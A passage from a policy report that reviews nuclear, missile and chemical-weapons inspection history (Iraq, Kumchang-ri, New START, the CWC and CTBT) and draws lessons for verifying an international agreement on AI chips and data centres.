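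The IAEA's third team spent part of July recovering and listing parts that the Iraqi army had scattered. Inspectors quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1991) said soldiers had wrecked many of the parts beyond recognition. UN officials later seized and destroyed what they found, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*.

### What the empty buildings showed

Iraq had stripped the buildings that the machines came from, but it could not easily hide what they were designed to do. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, inspectors found a hall of about 80 by 120 metres with 132 one-megawatt transformers beside it. An underground line supplied the site from a large substation several kilometres away. Iraqi officials said the hall was for making transformers, but the inspectors rejected this because the hall had none of the metalworking and coil-winding equipment such a factory would need. At Al Hamath,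 the Iraqis had emptied two undamaged buildings down to the walls and removed parts of the concrete floor. They first said that they repaired trucks there and then that they ran a machine shop, but the power and cooling capacity was far too large for either use. One of the overhead cranes was also strongly magnetised.

From this the team correctly concluded, before Iraq's declaration of 7 July, that Iraq was enriching uranium electromagnetically. But the inspectors wrongly judged that Tarmiya had never operated and had been 6 to 18 months from starting up. Eight separators had been running there when the war began, and Davis and Kay report that Iraq admitted to making about 600 grams of slightly enriched uranium at the site. The inspectors could infer the site's purpose from its buildings, but not reliably whether it had been used. Both would probably be harder to judge in an emptied data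 hall, which might have held only cryptocurrency miners.

Clearing a site too thoroughly can also draw attention. Between the first and second inspections, the Iraqis levelled two buildings at Tuwaitha with what the IAEA called inexplicable care. Inspectors suspected that the buildings had housed the early enrichment experiments.

### Iraq's concealment and the inspectors' answers

After Fallujah, the Security Council demanded in resolution 707 that Iraq stop moving or destroying weapons-related equipment without UNSCOM's prior consent, and that it let inspectors fly anywhere in the country. UNSCOM also gained the use of an American U-2 reconnaissance plane, which Kay said would have made the June chase a lot easier. But an inspector's diary for September 1991, published by the US Defense Department's archive GulfLINK (1997), records that Iraq was still refusing to allow helicopters, so the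 team confined its inspections to the area around Baghdad.

The weapons programme's records were harder to find than its magnets. Iraqi officials had been moving the records since inspections began, and with trivial exceptions inspectors found no documents at any research or production site. In September, Kay returned with 45 specialists to look for them. At dawn on 23 September, the team entered a design centre in Baghdad and found calculations for a nuclear weapon. The next day they found procurement and personnel files in buildings across the street from hotels that inspectors had used for months. Iraqi forces held the team in the car park for four days. Some inspectors had hidden documents and computer disks in their clothes, while others read pages to headquarters over a satellite telephone in case they lost the originals. The team eventually brought out about 70,000 pages, which analysts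 used to trace Iraq's suppliers.

The raids worked because Iraq did not know where the team was going. Iraqi agents had bugged the hotel rooms and the team's bus, so inspectors planned their visits while walking beside noisy roads. The diary published by GulfLINK mentions listening devices in a dresser lamp and daily searches of the rooms. Iraq could also read the IAEA's formal report on each inspection, since every member state was entitled to a copy. Kay's secretary noticed that Iraq and Iran were always the first to ask for one. Kelley (2023), a former nuclear inspector in Iraq, lists among the lessons of that work that inspectorates need a security culture fit for classified material. Another is that rights are hard to recover once given away, which applies to the right that Blix's notice rule gave up.

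Inspectors' secrecy could not overcome a refusal to let them in. On 5 July 1992, Iraqi officials barred UN teams from the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad and then organised hostile demonstrations against them, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). UNSCOM believed that the building held weapons records. A new team got in at the end of the month and found none, but Iraq had had more than three weeks to remove a few boxes of paper, so the search could not show whether the records had been there.

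Advance notice seems to have defeated the inspectors nearly every time in the early inspections. Davis and Kay write that Iraq frustrated every attempt before Fallujah, each made with at least six hours' notice. It is hard to say how often warnings worked overall, because nobody can count the documents that inspectors missed. The Security Council finally wrote a full movement freeze into resolution 1441 in November 2002. Inspectors could now declare an exclusion zone around a site, including the roads leading away from it, and Iraq had to stop all ground and air traffic there. By then Iraq no longer had the stockpiles inspectors were looking for, so nobody learned how the freeze would have worked against a real convoy.

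The inspectors' reliance on intelligence also led Iraqi officials to accuse Kay and later team leaders of working for the CIA. Kay maintained that inspectors had to give information to intelligence services as well as receive it, because much of what the services told them turned out to be wrong and only people who had been inside the buildings could correct it.

### Nine months to enter Kumchang-ri

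In North Korea, by contrast, the United States could watch the suspected site, near the village of Kumchang-ri, from above for as long as it liked, but had no right to enter. North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme at Yongbyon under the Agreed Framework of 1994. On 17 August 1998, The New York Times reported that American intelligence had found a huge underground complex being dug into a mountainside about 40 kilometres from Yongbyon. Officials quoted in the story believed the complex was the centrepiece of an effort to revive the weapons programme, according to the summary in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998).

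North Korea denied that the site was nuclear and asked for $300 million to let Americans look. After four rounds of talks, the two governments reached an agreement on 16 March 1999. The United States would start a project to improve potato growing in North Korea, and North Korea would admit an American team in May and allow later visits. American officials insisted that they were not paying for access and that their food aid was purely humanitarian, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. Critics doubted this. According to *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, North Korea received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, after the visit.

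Negotiators reached an agreement 211 days after the newspaper story, and the team arrived at the site 65 days after that, on 20 May. Access therefore took 276 days, or about nine months. Congress had been briefed on the digging in spring 1998, so the American government had known about it for at least a few months before the story.

Fourteen Americans spent three days at the site. They measured and filmed every underground area and crossed the tunnels repeatedly by a route of their own choosing. The State Department reported on 25 June that the digging was almost complete, that nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock, and that there was no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints these findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni* reports that the tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium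 reactor of the type built at Yongbyon and poorly designed for a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. With substantial changes, they could support such a facility in future.

### What an empty site proves

At the State Department's briefing on 28 May, a reporter asked whether North Korea had stalled until it could pull the wool over American eyes. Bayes' rule gives a way to think about the question. Let p be the probability, before the visit, that the site once held the suspected equipment, and let c be the chance that an operator who had equipment there would have removed it before inspectors came. A site that never held any is certain to be empty. If inspectors find nothing, then

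P(equipment was there | empty) = pc / (pc + 1 − p)

Suppose an operator has a 10 per cent chance of clearing the site within a day and a 95 per cent chance within nine months.

| Inspectors enter | Chance of an empty site if it was used | Chance of an empty site if it was never used | Probability it was used, starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a day | 0.10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
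| After nine months | 0.95 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

An inspection after one day would change most people's minds, but finding an empty site after nine months can leave believers and sceptics with almost the same opinions as before, because both would have predicted it.

Watching the site during the delay can restore much of the lost information. State Department spokesman James Rubin told reporters that the United States had "other ways of monitoring the site" (U.S. State Department, *Daily Press Briefing*, 1999). If satellites would have caught four out of five attempts to remove a reactor's equipment, the chance of an unseen removal falls from 0.95 to 0.19. If the site was initially as likely as not to have been used, finding it empty then lowers that probability to 0.16. Satellites might catch only one in five attempts to remove servers in ordinary trucks, and the probability would then be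 0.43. A long delay is therefore far more damaging when the equipment is easy to move unnoticed.

The refusal is evidence too, but its weight depends on why an innocent host might refuse. If a guilty government is twice as likely to stall as an innocent one, stalling raises even odds of guilt to two to one. North Korea had a reason to stall whether or not it was guilty, since it was asking for $300 million. Buying access to one site may encourage other governments to hold out for payment, and inspectors would then learn less from their refusals.

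### Mistaken intelligence or an abandoned site

The simplest reading of Kumchang-ri is that American intelligence was wrong. Some officials had doubted the story from the start. In August 1998, workers had not begun pouring cement for foundations, and analysts thought the project was two to six years from completion, according to FAS. Defense Secretary William Cohen said within a week of the disclosure that there was no information showing a violation, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August 1998*. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, a former State Department official, blamed leaks by intelligence staff who wanted to influence policy, and pointed out that North Korea put many kinds of things underground. He recommended an inspection before anyone drew conclusions.

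The tunnels may instead have been empty because North Korea used the nine months to clear the site, or gave up a nuclear plan once the Americans had found it. Suspicion was reasonable, since the military crew that had built Yongbyon was working there, and dams and a pipeline could have supplied a reactor with cooling water. NTI also cites a defector who said the tunnels carried exhaust from a uranium mill about 30 kilometres away. That claim reached the public through a Chinese debriefing later translated into Korean, and the distance makes it hard to believe without other support.

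Removal and abandonment have to be assessed separately. Removal is very unlikely because the Americans found bare rock, which is much stronger evidence against it than an empty room would be. A reactor or reprocessing plant needs foundations, drains and heavy fittings. If North Korea had a 5 per cent chance of stripping all that out in nine months without leaving a trace, even odds of removal would fall to about 1 to 20. Rubin argued similarly that construction had not reached the stage at which equipment would arrive.

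Bare rock is much weaker evidence against an abandoned plan, since a half-dug reactor site and a half-dug food store could both look like that. The tunnel measurements are stronger evidence. If only one in five planned reactor sites would have had tunnels of this unsuitable shape, while a site with another purpose could easily have had them, the probability of a nuclear plan would fall from 0.5 to 0.17. North Korea could have changed the layout after August 1998, so the true probability may be higher. The Americans were therefore probably wrong about the site's purpose, and almost certainly wrong if they thought it was already in use.

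The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) lists a probable test site for high explosives at Kumchang-ni, another spelling of the same place name. Such a site can serve nuclear weapons development, but its presence doesn't show that anyone planned a reactor in the tunnels 28 years earlier.

The Americans secured a right to return. A second team found the tunnels still empty and unfinished in May 2000, according to the Washington File's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000). Rubin had argued that the prospect of annual visits would discourage North Korea from using the site for nuclear purposes. Return visits would be at least as useful at an empty data hall, because if its power and cooling were intact, an operator could bring the servers back in a few truckloads.

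## Mobile missiles and the treaties that made them countable

The inspectors in Iraq and North Korea suspected particular sites but had no agreed list of what should have been there. The United States and the Soviet Union had to count weapons designed to move, and they solved much of the problem by first drawing up such a list.

A missile in a silo has fixed coordinates, so an enemy can aim at it. A road-mobile missile sits on a truck that can drive into a forest when war seems near, and the Soviet Union also put some missiles on trains. If a satellite photographs nine launchers at a base on Monday and nine on a road 200 kilometres away on Friday, an analyst can't tell from the pictures whether the country has nine launchers or eighteen.

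Three treaties covered mobile missiles. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and gave the United States and the Soviet Union three years to destroy them (State Department, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 1987). START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, limited long-range nuclear forces, including mobile ones. New START allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

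Neither side would let the other track its launchers continuously, because a launcher whose position the enemy always knows is no safer than a silo. The treaties had to make the missiles countable while leaving them hard to hit. Governments that fear attacks on their data centres may want something similar from an AI agreement. Baker points out that the two nuclear powers were still willing to tell each other where their weapon bases were.

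### Following the missiles

Under New START, each side declared twice a year how many warheads its deployed missiles carried, in total and at each base, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). Each side also supplied scale diagrams of the inspection sites, showing their boundaries and road and rail exits. Such a diagram would have helped Kay's team at Fallujah, because American analysts had missed the compound's back exit.

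Under New START, every missile had a unique identifier, a permanent number on its first stage. START I had required identifiers only on missiles for mobile launchers. For missiles kept in launch canisters, the tubes that protect them in transit, New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* required the same number on the canister. The owner applied the number with its own technology, so it could have put the same one on two missiles. But inspectors would have caught the duplicate if they saw both missiles, and the owner couldn't choose which sites they visited.

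Between data exchanges, each side notified the other of changes, generally within five days. When a missile went into storage, its warheads left the deployed total, so the other side could use these notices to track small changes in warhead numbers as well as missile locations.

START I also limited where mobile launchers could go. Up to ten of them shared a restricted area of at most 5 square kilometres, where satellites could count them. On routine patrols they had to stay within a deployment area of at most 125,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of England, which gave them far more room to hide. After an exercise in which launchers dispersed more widely, the other side could inspect up to 40 per cent of the bases involved to check that the missiles had returned or were otherwise accounted for. New START dropped the limits on where launchers could go but kept the declared bases.

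Garage roofs hide mobile launchers from satellites, so START I let each side ask the other to display its launchers in the open up to seven times a year. Within 12 hours of a request, crews at the chosen restricted areas had to open the roofs and move the launchers beside the garages or halfway out of them, then leave them there until 18 hours after the request. The INF Treaty allowed six hours to comply with similar requests at Soviet SS-25 bases. The treaty permitted the SS-25, but crews might have hidden the banned SS-20 among the SS-25s.

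The two missiles also had similar first stages and came from the same factory in Votkinsk, Russia. From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its gate around the clock, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. They could stop and check any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile and ignore the rest. American monitoring at Votkinsk continued under START I until December 2009. New START instead required 48 hours' notice before each new missile left the plant.

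Inspections tested whether the declarations were true. The INF Treaty allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15, then 10 until they ended in 2001. New START allowed 18 a year, ten at operational bases and eight at other sites, such as storage facilities. START I's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles* let inspectors confirm both the declared numbers and the absence of any other listed item, so finding an extra missile was as serious as finding one missing.

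Together, these rules meant that a missile could move without dropping out of the count. To cheat, a country would have had to build a missile without sending it past the factory gate, then store, service and move it without using any declared site. This was possible, but it would have required a second missile force with its own factory, depots and crews. Each additional site would have given satellites and informants another chance to detect the cheating.

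### One inspection, from the airport to the warhead count

The table follows an American inspection of a Russian base for road-mobile missiles under New START, using the longest times the treaty allowed.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 32 hours before landing | The United States announces that a team is coming but does not name the base |
| Hour 0 | Up to ten inspectors land in Moscow or Ulan-Ude, and Russian escorts examine their equipment |
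| Hour 4 | The team leader names the base in writing |
| Hour 5 | Russia freezes movement at the base |
| Hour 28 | The escorts deliver the team, and from now on launchers may not move even within the site |
| After arrival | The escorts declare how many warheads each missile at the base carries, and the team then picks one missile |
| Next few hours | Russian crews prepare the missile's front section, and the inspectors count the warheads |

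The freeze at hour 5 makes relocation useless. From then on, Russia may not remove missiles or mobile launchers, or any container, closed vehicle or covered object large enough to hold one. Crews also may not start taking warheads off missiles. At the decay model's rate of 20 per cent a day, an effective freeze after one hour raises the chance of finding the target from 82 per cent to more than 99. The long notice before landing does limited harm, because a cheat doesn't yet know which base to clear and would have to clear them all.

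The freeze has gaps, though. For up to 23 hours, while the inspectors are travelling, it depends on Russia to comply, and only satellites or spies might see a launcher leave. It also covers only launchers at the base when it begins, so one already on patrol can stay away. However, a base whose launchers were always on patrol when inspectors came would look suspicious.

The order of the steps after arrival also matters, because Russia has to declare the number of warheads on every missile before it knows which one the team will choose. A false figure for any missile therefore carries some risk of detection. If one missile in twenty carried more warheads than declared and the team chose at random, ten inspections would find at least one such missile about 40 per cent of the time. Thirty inspections over three years would raise the chance to 79 per cent.

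The warhead count is a good example of managed access. The launcher may drive to a separate building for the count, but the inspectors may follow and keep it in sight. They check that the building contains no other warheads, then watch or seal the exits while Russian crews work inside. The crews may cover each warhead to hide its design. Each inspector then has up to 15 minutes to look from at most five metres away. The inspectors need only count the covered shapes and compare the number with the declaration. Afterwards they check that no spare warheads remain outside the front section.

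### How the system performed

The INF Treaty led to the elimination of 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Baker finds no known major failure in the verification of INF, START I or New START, and says that the system detected the few serious violations known to have been attempted. In one of these cases, the United States accused Russia of developing a new ground-launched cruise missile of a banned type. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty, which lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). INF inspections had ended more than a decade before the accusation, so it was intelligence services that discovered the missile. Baker's finding also covers only known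 violations, and others may have gone undetected.

New START inspections ran at full capacity for years. The United States and Russia had carried out 252 by February 2018, or exactly 18 a year each for seven years, according to the Arms Control Association. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), published for the American Society of International Law, lists 328 inspections by February 2023, although they had stopped three years earlier, and 25,449 notifications, or about six a day. Both countries met the 2018 deadline for their reductions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

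Even so, Russia complained in 2018 about how the United States had converted some submarine missile launchers and B-52H bombers that it no longer counted under the treaty. Both sides knew where the inspected launchers and bombers were but disagreed about what they could still do.

Inspections stopped for reasons that had little to do with mobile missiles. The United States and Russia agreed to pause them in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the United States asked to resume in August 2022, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt, arguing that American travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors out. The United States replied that Russian inspectors could travel, and that the exemption clause was meant for specific problems at individual sites. An AI agreement with a similar clause should probably require the host to name the site and the reason, and set an end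 date for the exemption.

President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, and Russia stopped sending the required data and notifications on the 28th. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Putin's conditions for resuming included an end to American support for Ukraine. The United States withheld its own data update in March and its notifications from June. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's limits despite the suspension.

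Without inspections or notices, American analysts had to judge that promise from intelligence alone. The State Department concluded with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but that it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, had put it at 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. Satellites and spies could apparently rule out a large violation, but ruling out a small one required the list and the inspections. The State Department admits that even these would have left some uncertainty. The information they had provided also became less useful every month, because a list of movable items goes out of date much as a location report does.

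New START expired on 5 February 2026. That month, the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported that no binding limits on the US and Russian nuclear arsenals remained and that no talks on new limits were under way, although President Trump had called for a better treaty.

### Whether chips can be counted the same way

In its last declaration, Russia had 540 deployed missiles and bombers, all belonging to its armed forces, while companies have bought millions of AI chips, which they resell, rent out and scrap. Missiles are also much larger. A Topol, the Russian name for the SS-25, weighs about 45 tonnes and needs a seven-axle truck, whereas two servers with sixteen H100 chips between them weigh about 260 kilograms and fit in a van.

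Despite these differences, the movement freeze would adapt best, because inspectors need only name an address and don't need a list of chips. New START's version would let a delivery van leave because a van can't hold a missile, so a freeze at a suspected data centre would have to cover every vehicle. It would also have to apply to sites the host had never declared, which New START gave inspectors no right to enter. A freeze on vehicles also wouldn't stop anyone from sending a model checkpoint over the network. Yearly inspection quotas also work without a list, although inspectors would then have to use their inspections to follow up tips.

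Data exchanges, notices of moves and unique identifiers all require an existing chip register, which records what chips there are, who holds them and where. A serial number on a server in a warehouse is little help unless somebody has recorded where that server should be. The manufacturer's sales records may identify the first buyer, but that buyer may have resold the server years ago.

Inspectors do not need to check every chip to have a good chance of detecting that some are missing. Suppose a register lists ten million chips and someone has secretly moved ten thousand of them, or one in a thousand. If inspectors ask to see 3,000 chips chosen at random from the register, they have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the missing ones. Three thousand checks are a lot of work, but inspectors could do many of them in a few large halls.

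Bad record-keeping is a more serious problem. If 1 per cent of the chips on the register are missing for innocent reasons, such as unrecorded scrapping or a typing error, the same sample will turn up about 30 of those and only about three stolen ones, and inspectors couldn't tell them apart. Unlike a missing missile, which is an international incident, a missing chip is usually a clerical matter. Inspectors could therefore use the register to expose a covert cluster only if it were kept far more accurately than most companies keep their inventories. A single cluster of ten thousand chips has about five hardware faults a day. Not every fault means replacing a chip, but the cluster could still produce nearly as many events to record as the six notices a day that covered two nuclear arsenals.

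Registering whole servers or racks, or exempting small owners, would reduce the paperwork. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which also provides for notices of chip transfers, bans concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The ban works as declared bases did for missiles, because a larger cluster anywhere else is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. It also leaves a loophole, because a buyer could collect 10,000 chips in 625 legal lots of 16.

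Open display wouldn't work for AI facilities, because a satellite image taken through an open roof would show racks but not how many chips they hold. Electronic location checks, in which a chip helps to prove where it is, might do a similar job for registered chips.

Factory-gate monitoring looks like the best way to start a register. Scher and colleagues' approach relies on how few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading chips, although inspectors would also need access to Chinese plants. Inspectors at Votkinsk could let small vehicles pass, but at a chip factory they would have to check them too, because a valuable load of chips fits in a suitcase. Chip factories also discard many defective chips, and a dishonest manager could record good ones as scrap. Inspectors would therefore have to count chips inside the plant, when each one gets its serial number,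 and watch the rejects being destroyed.

A gate count also misses chips sold before it began. The INF Treaty avoided this problem because each side declared its existing missiles and the other side's inspectors checked them within the first three months. Nobody could do that for millions of chips already spread across the world. If total computing capacity doubles every year, chips from before the register will make up at most an eighth of it after three years. But ten thousand unregistered H100s would still be enough for a forbidden training run, and under a treaty that slowed chip production, the older chips' share would fall much more slowly.

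Baker recommends building an initial, incomplete system early, with legal powers that governments can extend once they have the political will. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the more important long-range ones. Starting early also matters for chips because every year without a count at the factory adds to the stock that inspectors will later have to find by other means.

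## Inspection on demand under the chemical weapons and nuclear test treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any of its 193 members demand an inspection of any site on another member's territory, including undeclared sites, which inspectors had no right to enter under New START. No member has ever used this right, but if one did, the accused government would have to let inspectors in.

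The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, storing and using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Article IX creates the right to a challenge inspection, and Part X of the Verification Annex sets the deadlines. Both texts are on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, in *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* respectively.

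### Five days from notice to entry

A member state sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council. The request names the country, the airport where the team will land, the size and type of the site, and the suspected breach. The exact location can follow, as long as the OPCW can pass it to the accused state at least 12 hours before the team lands. The council therefore knows which state is under suspicion before that state has the address, and an accused state with only one site of the described type could guess the location.

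The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all the council's members (31 of 41) find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

The table shows what happens at an undeclared site if the OPCW gives the shortest permitted notice and the host uses all the time it is allowed.

| Hours after notice | What happens |
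|---|---|
| 0 | The OPCW gives the host the address |
| 12 | The inspectors land |
| 24 | The host must begin recording the vehicles that leave |
| 36 | The host must accept the requested perimeter or propose a wider one |
| 48 | The inspectors reach the perimeter and start watching the exits themselves |
| 120 | The host must let them in |
| 204 | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

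Access takes five days in all, mainly because the two sides may argue for up to 72 hours about where the perimeter runs. One draft AI agreement would allow only 24 hours. In the decay model, a five-day delay leaves a 0.35 chance of finding the chips. The chance would rise to 0.64 if nothing could leave unseen once the inspectors reached the perimeter. It would be 0.86 if exit monitoring began after 12 hours, but that would need a stricter rule than the convention's, under which even the host's own record of exits can start a full day after notice.

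Declared plants get 39 hours from notice to entry, about a third of the time undeclared sites get. Their perimeter is already on file, so the host must bring inspectors to it within 24 hours of landing and let them in after a briefing of at most three hours. An AI agreement that copied these deadlines would make inspections slowest at undeclared sites, where speed matters most.

A five-day delay does less harm in a search for chemical weapons because the chemicals, unlike AI chips, leave residues. Inspectors may take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water as soon as they reach the perimeter. In 1992, almost four years after an attack on Birjinni, a Kurdish village in Iraq, investigators collected soil from the bomb craters, and British chemists found breakdown products of the nerve agent sarin in it.

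A real inspection might start even more slowly. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that, at the end of May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW which airports its teams could use, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. A shortage of airline seats can also delay a team. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a fictional case, worked through by experts, in which the OPCW wanted to send 30 inspectors but the two airlines serving the country had room for only ten on each flight.

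### What exit monitoring would catch

Exit monitoring starts before the inspectors arrive, when the host has to record every land, air and water vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter. The host can keep a traffic log, take photographs, film the exits or use chemical sensors that the inspectors supply, or it can let members of the inspection team do the recording. Once at the perimeter, the inspectors identify the exits, log and film the traffic, and may go under escort to any other part of the perimeter to check for more exits. They work in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the outside of the site.

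| What leaves the site | Can inspectors record it? | Can they inspect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Truck, aircraft or boat | Yes | Yes, under managed access |
| Private passenger car | Yes | No |
| Person on foot | Only by agreement | No |
| Data sent over a network | No rule covers it | No |

Under managed access at the gate, the host may keep part of a truck's load covered, but it must then make "every reasonable effort" to show that the truck is unrelated to the suspected breach. Inspectors may also use sensors or search vehicles at random if the host agrees. The convention's rules provide a record of removals but do not forbid a truck to leave. The Security Council's 2002 resolution on Iraq did provide for a ban on removals.

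An AI operator could exploit several gaps. The ten to twenty trucks needed to move 1,250 servers could leave in the first 24 hours after notice, when nobody has to record departures. For the next 24 hours, the host may be keeping the log itself and could leave trucks out of it, although if a satellite photographed one of them, the false log would also become evidence against the host. After that, the operator could still use private cars, which inspectors cannot search. An H100 sold as a plug-in card weighs a little over a kilogram, so a hundred staff cars carrying a hundred cards each could take away ten thousand. Most training servers use a bulkier version that is awkward to remove, which would make this slower but still possible. An AI version of these rules should therefore start the record at the moment of notice and allow searches of private cars.

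Freezing equipment in place can work for much longer if the host cooperates. In 2025, the OPCW and Syria's new authorities postponed a visit to a military base because travel there was unsafe. The OPCW (2026) reports that it had advised Syria to guard some undeclared items where they were, since some might count as chemical weapons. Inspectors reached the base on 27 January 2026. The new government had inherited the items from the previous regime, so it had little reason to hide them.

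### Why nobody has asked

In July 2025, the OPCW reported that no member had requested a challenge inspection since 1997, and no request had become public by the start of December 2026. A government has to make the accusation because the OPCW's own staff cannot open an investigation, as its head reminded the council in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

Governments have suspected violations throughout this time. By 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, which Iran denied. The United States, Israel and several Western allies still believe that Iran has a secret chemical weapons programme, according to *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (Stricker, 2026).

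Members have had other ways to pursue their concerns. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes informal clarification, technical assistance and deadlines set by the council. The OPCW has also sent special missions to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Its Syrian fact-finding mission began in 2014 under an agreement with the Syrian government, according to The Century Foundation. Ukraine later asked for an independent body to investigate alleged chemical attacks on its territory, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*.

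All of these missions dealt with the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals, and usually the country with the victims invited the inspectors. A government that is secretly making weapons won't invite anyone. Another member can ask it for a written explanation, but doing so reveals the suspicion and gives the government ten days to answer. At the rates in the decay model, a ten-day wait would cut the chance of finding hidden chips to about 13 per cent. The availability of other channels therefore explains the lack of challenge inspections after poisonings much better than it explains the lack of one in Iran.

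For suspected production sites, the political risks probably matter more. Tucker expected governments to worry about a retaliatory request, which could bring inspectors to the accuser's own military laboratories. After every challenge inspection, the council must consider whether the accuser abused its right to request one, and it can make an abuser pay part of the cost. John Bolton, then the US official responsible for arms control, complained in January 2002 that some members treated the procedure itself as an abuse of political power.

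States may also avoid requesting an inspection to protect their intelligence sources. A request must include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion, and it goes to the full council. Iran was a member in 2002, so a US request to inspect Iran that year would have described the US evidence to Iran. The word "appropriate" leaves room to withhold details, but a vague request is easier to call abusive.

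An accuser also has to consider that inspectors may find nothing. Tucker thought they were unlikely to find filled munitions and more likely to find a pattern of anomalies. If they found an empty hall, the host would surely claim that this proved its innocence, even if the inspectors had waited a long time to get in. This should worry accusers most where evidence is easy to move, so it would probably be a greater concern in AI cases than it has been in chemical ones.

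Governments rarely explain why they didn't request an inspection, so it's hard to say which motive mattered most. In February 2002, US officials said they had some candidate sites in mind. Arms Control Today's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* reports that when Bolton was asked why the United States had not yet made a request, he replied that the OPCW was "a very troubled organization". That may have been the real reason or just a convenient one. The unused right may also have deterred some violations, but nobody could observe that effect.

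Governments that suspected a violation have sometimes used force instead of requesting an inspection. An American-led coalition bombed Syria on 14 April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection. In June 2025, Israel destroyed an Iranian research complex where it said Iran was developing chemical weapons. Israel has signed the convention but never ratified it, so it had no right to request an inspection.

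The OPCW may also be less able to respond now. In November 2026, it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The organisation's financial advisers had warned in July of cancelled or postponed inspections, according to Stricker and Koblentz's opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat*.

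New START allowed yearly inspections without any accusation, and a similar rule could make inspections of AI sites politically easier to request. An AI agreement could give each party a yearly quota of inspections at any site, declared or not, with no reasons required. A government with a good tip about one site could inspect it along with nine others, and the host would find it hard to tell which inspection was based on intelligence. The drawback is that the nine sites not under suspicion would also have to admit inspectors.

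### Nuclear test evidence that fades by itself

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also allows inspections on request, but bases their timetable on how quickly the physical evidence decays. The treaty is not in force because all 44 countries on a fixed list must ratify it first. Eight have not, including the United States and China, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Inspectors have therefore only rehearsed the procedure, most elaborately in Jordan in 2014.

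An underground nuclear explosion opens a cavity in the rock, which goes on cracking and settling for weeks. Seismometers placed nearby can use these small aftershocks to locate the cavity. The explosion also produces radioactive xenon, while its neutrons turn calcium in the surrounding rock into argon-37. Neither gas reacts with the rock, so some of it may seep up to the surface. The fraction of a gas left after t days is

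2^(−t/h)

where h is its half-life in days. The table ignores xenon that continues to form after the explosion as radioactive iodine decays.

| Gas | Half-life | Left after 6 days | Left after 25 days | Left after 130 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9 hours | 0.002% | None measurable | None measurable |
| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days | 45% | 4% | None measurable |
| Xenon-131m | 12 days | 71% | 24% | 0.05% |
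| Argon-37 | 35 days | 89% | 61% | 8% |

The treaty's Executive Council must decide on a request within 96 hours, and inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request. They would arrive too late to detect xenon-135 but in time to detect aftershocks and gases that decay more slowly. They send a progress report within 25 days of the council's approval, after which a majority of the council can end the inspection. Otherwise it lasts up to 60 days and can be extended to 130. The long stay is useful because gas can take weeks to reach the surface and the search area may cover 1,000 square kilometres.

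Under the nuclear test treaty, at least 30 of the council's 51 members must vote for an inspection, so 22 governments can block one by abstaining. Under the chemical weapons rule, abstentions help the inspection go ahead.

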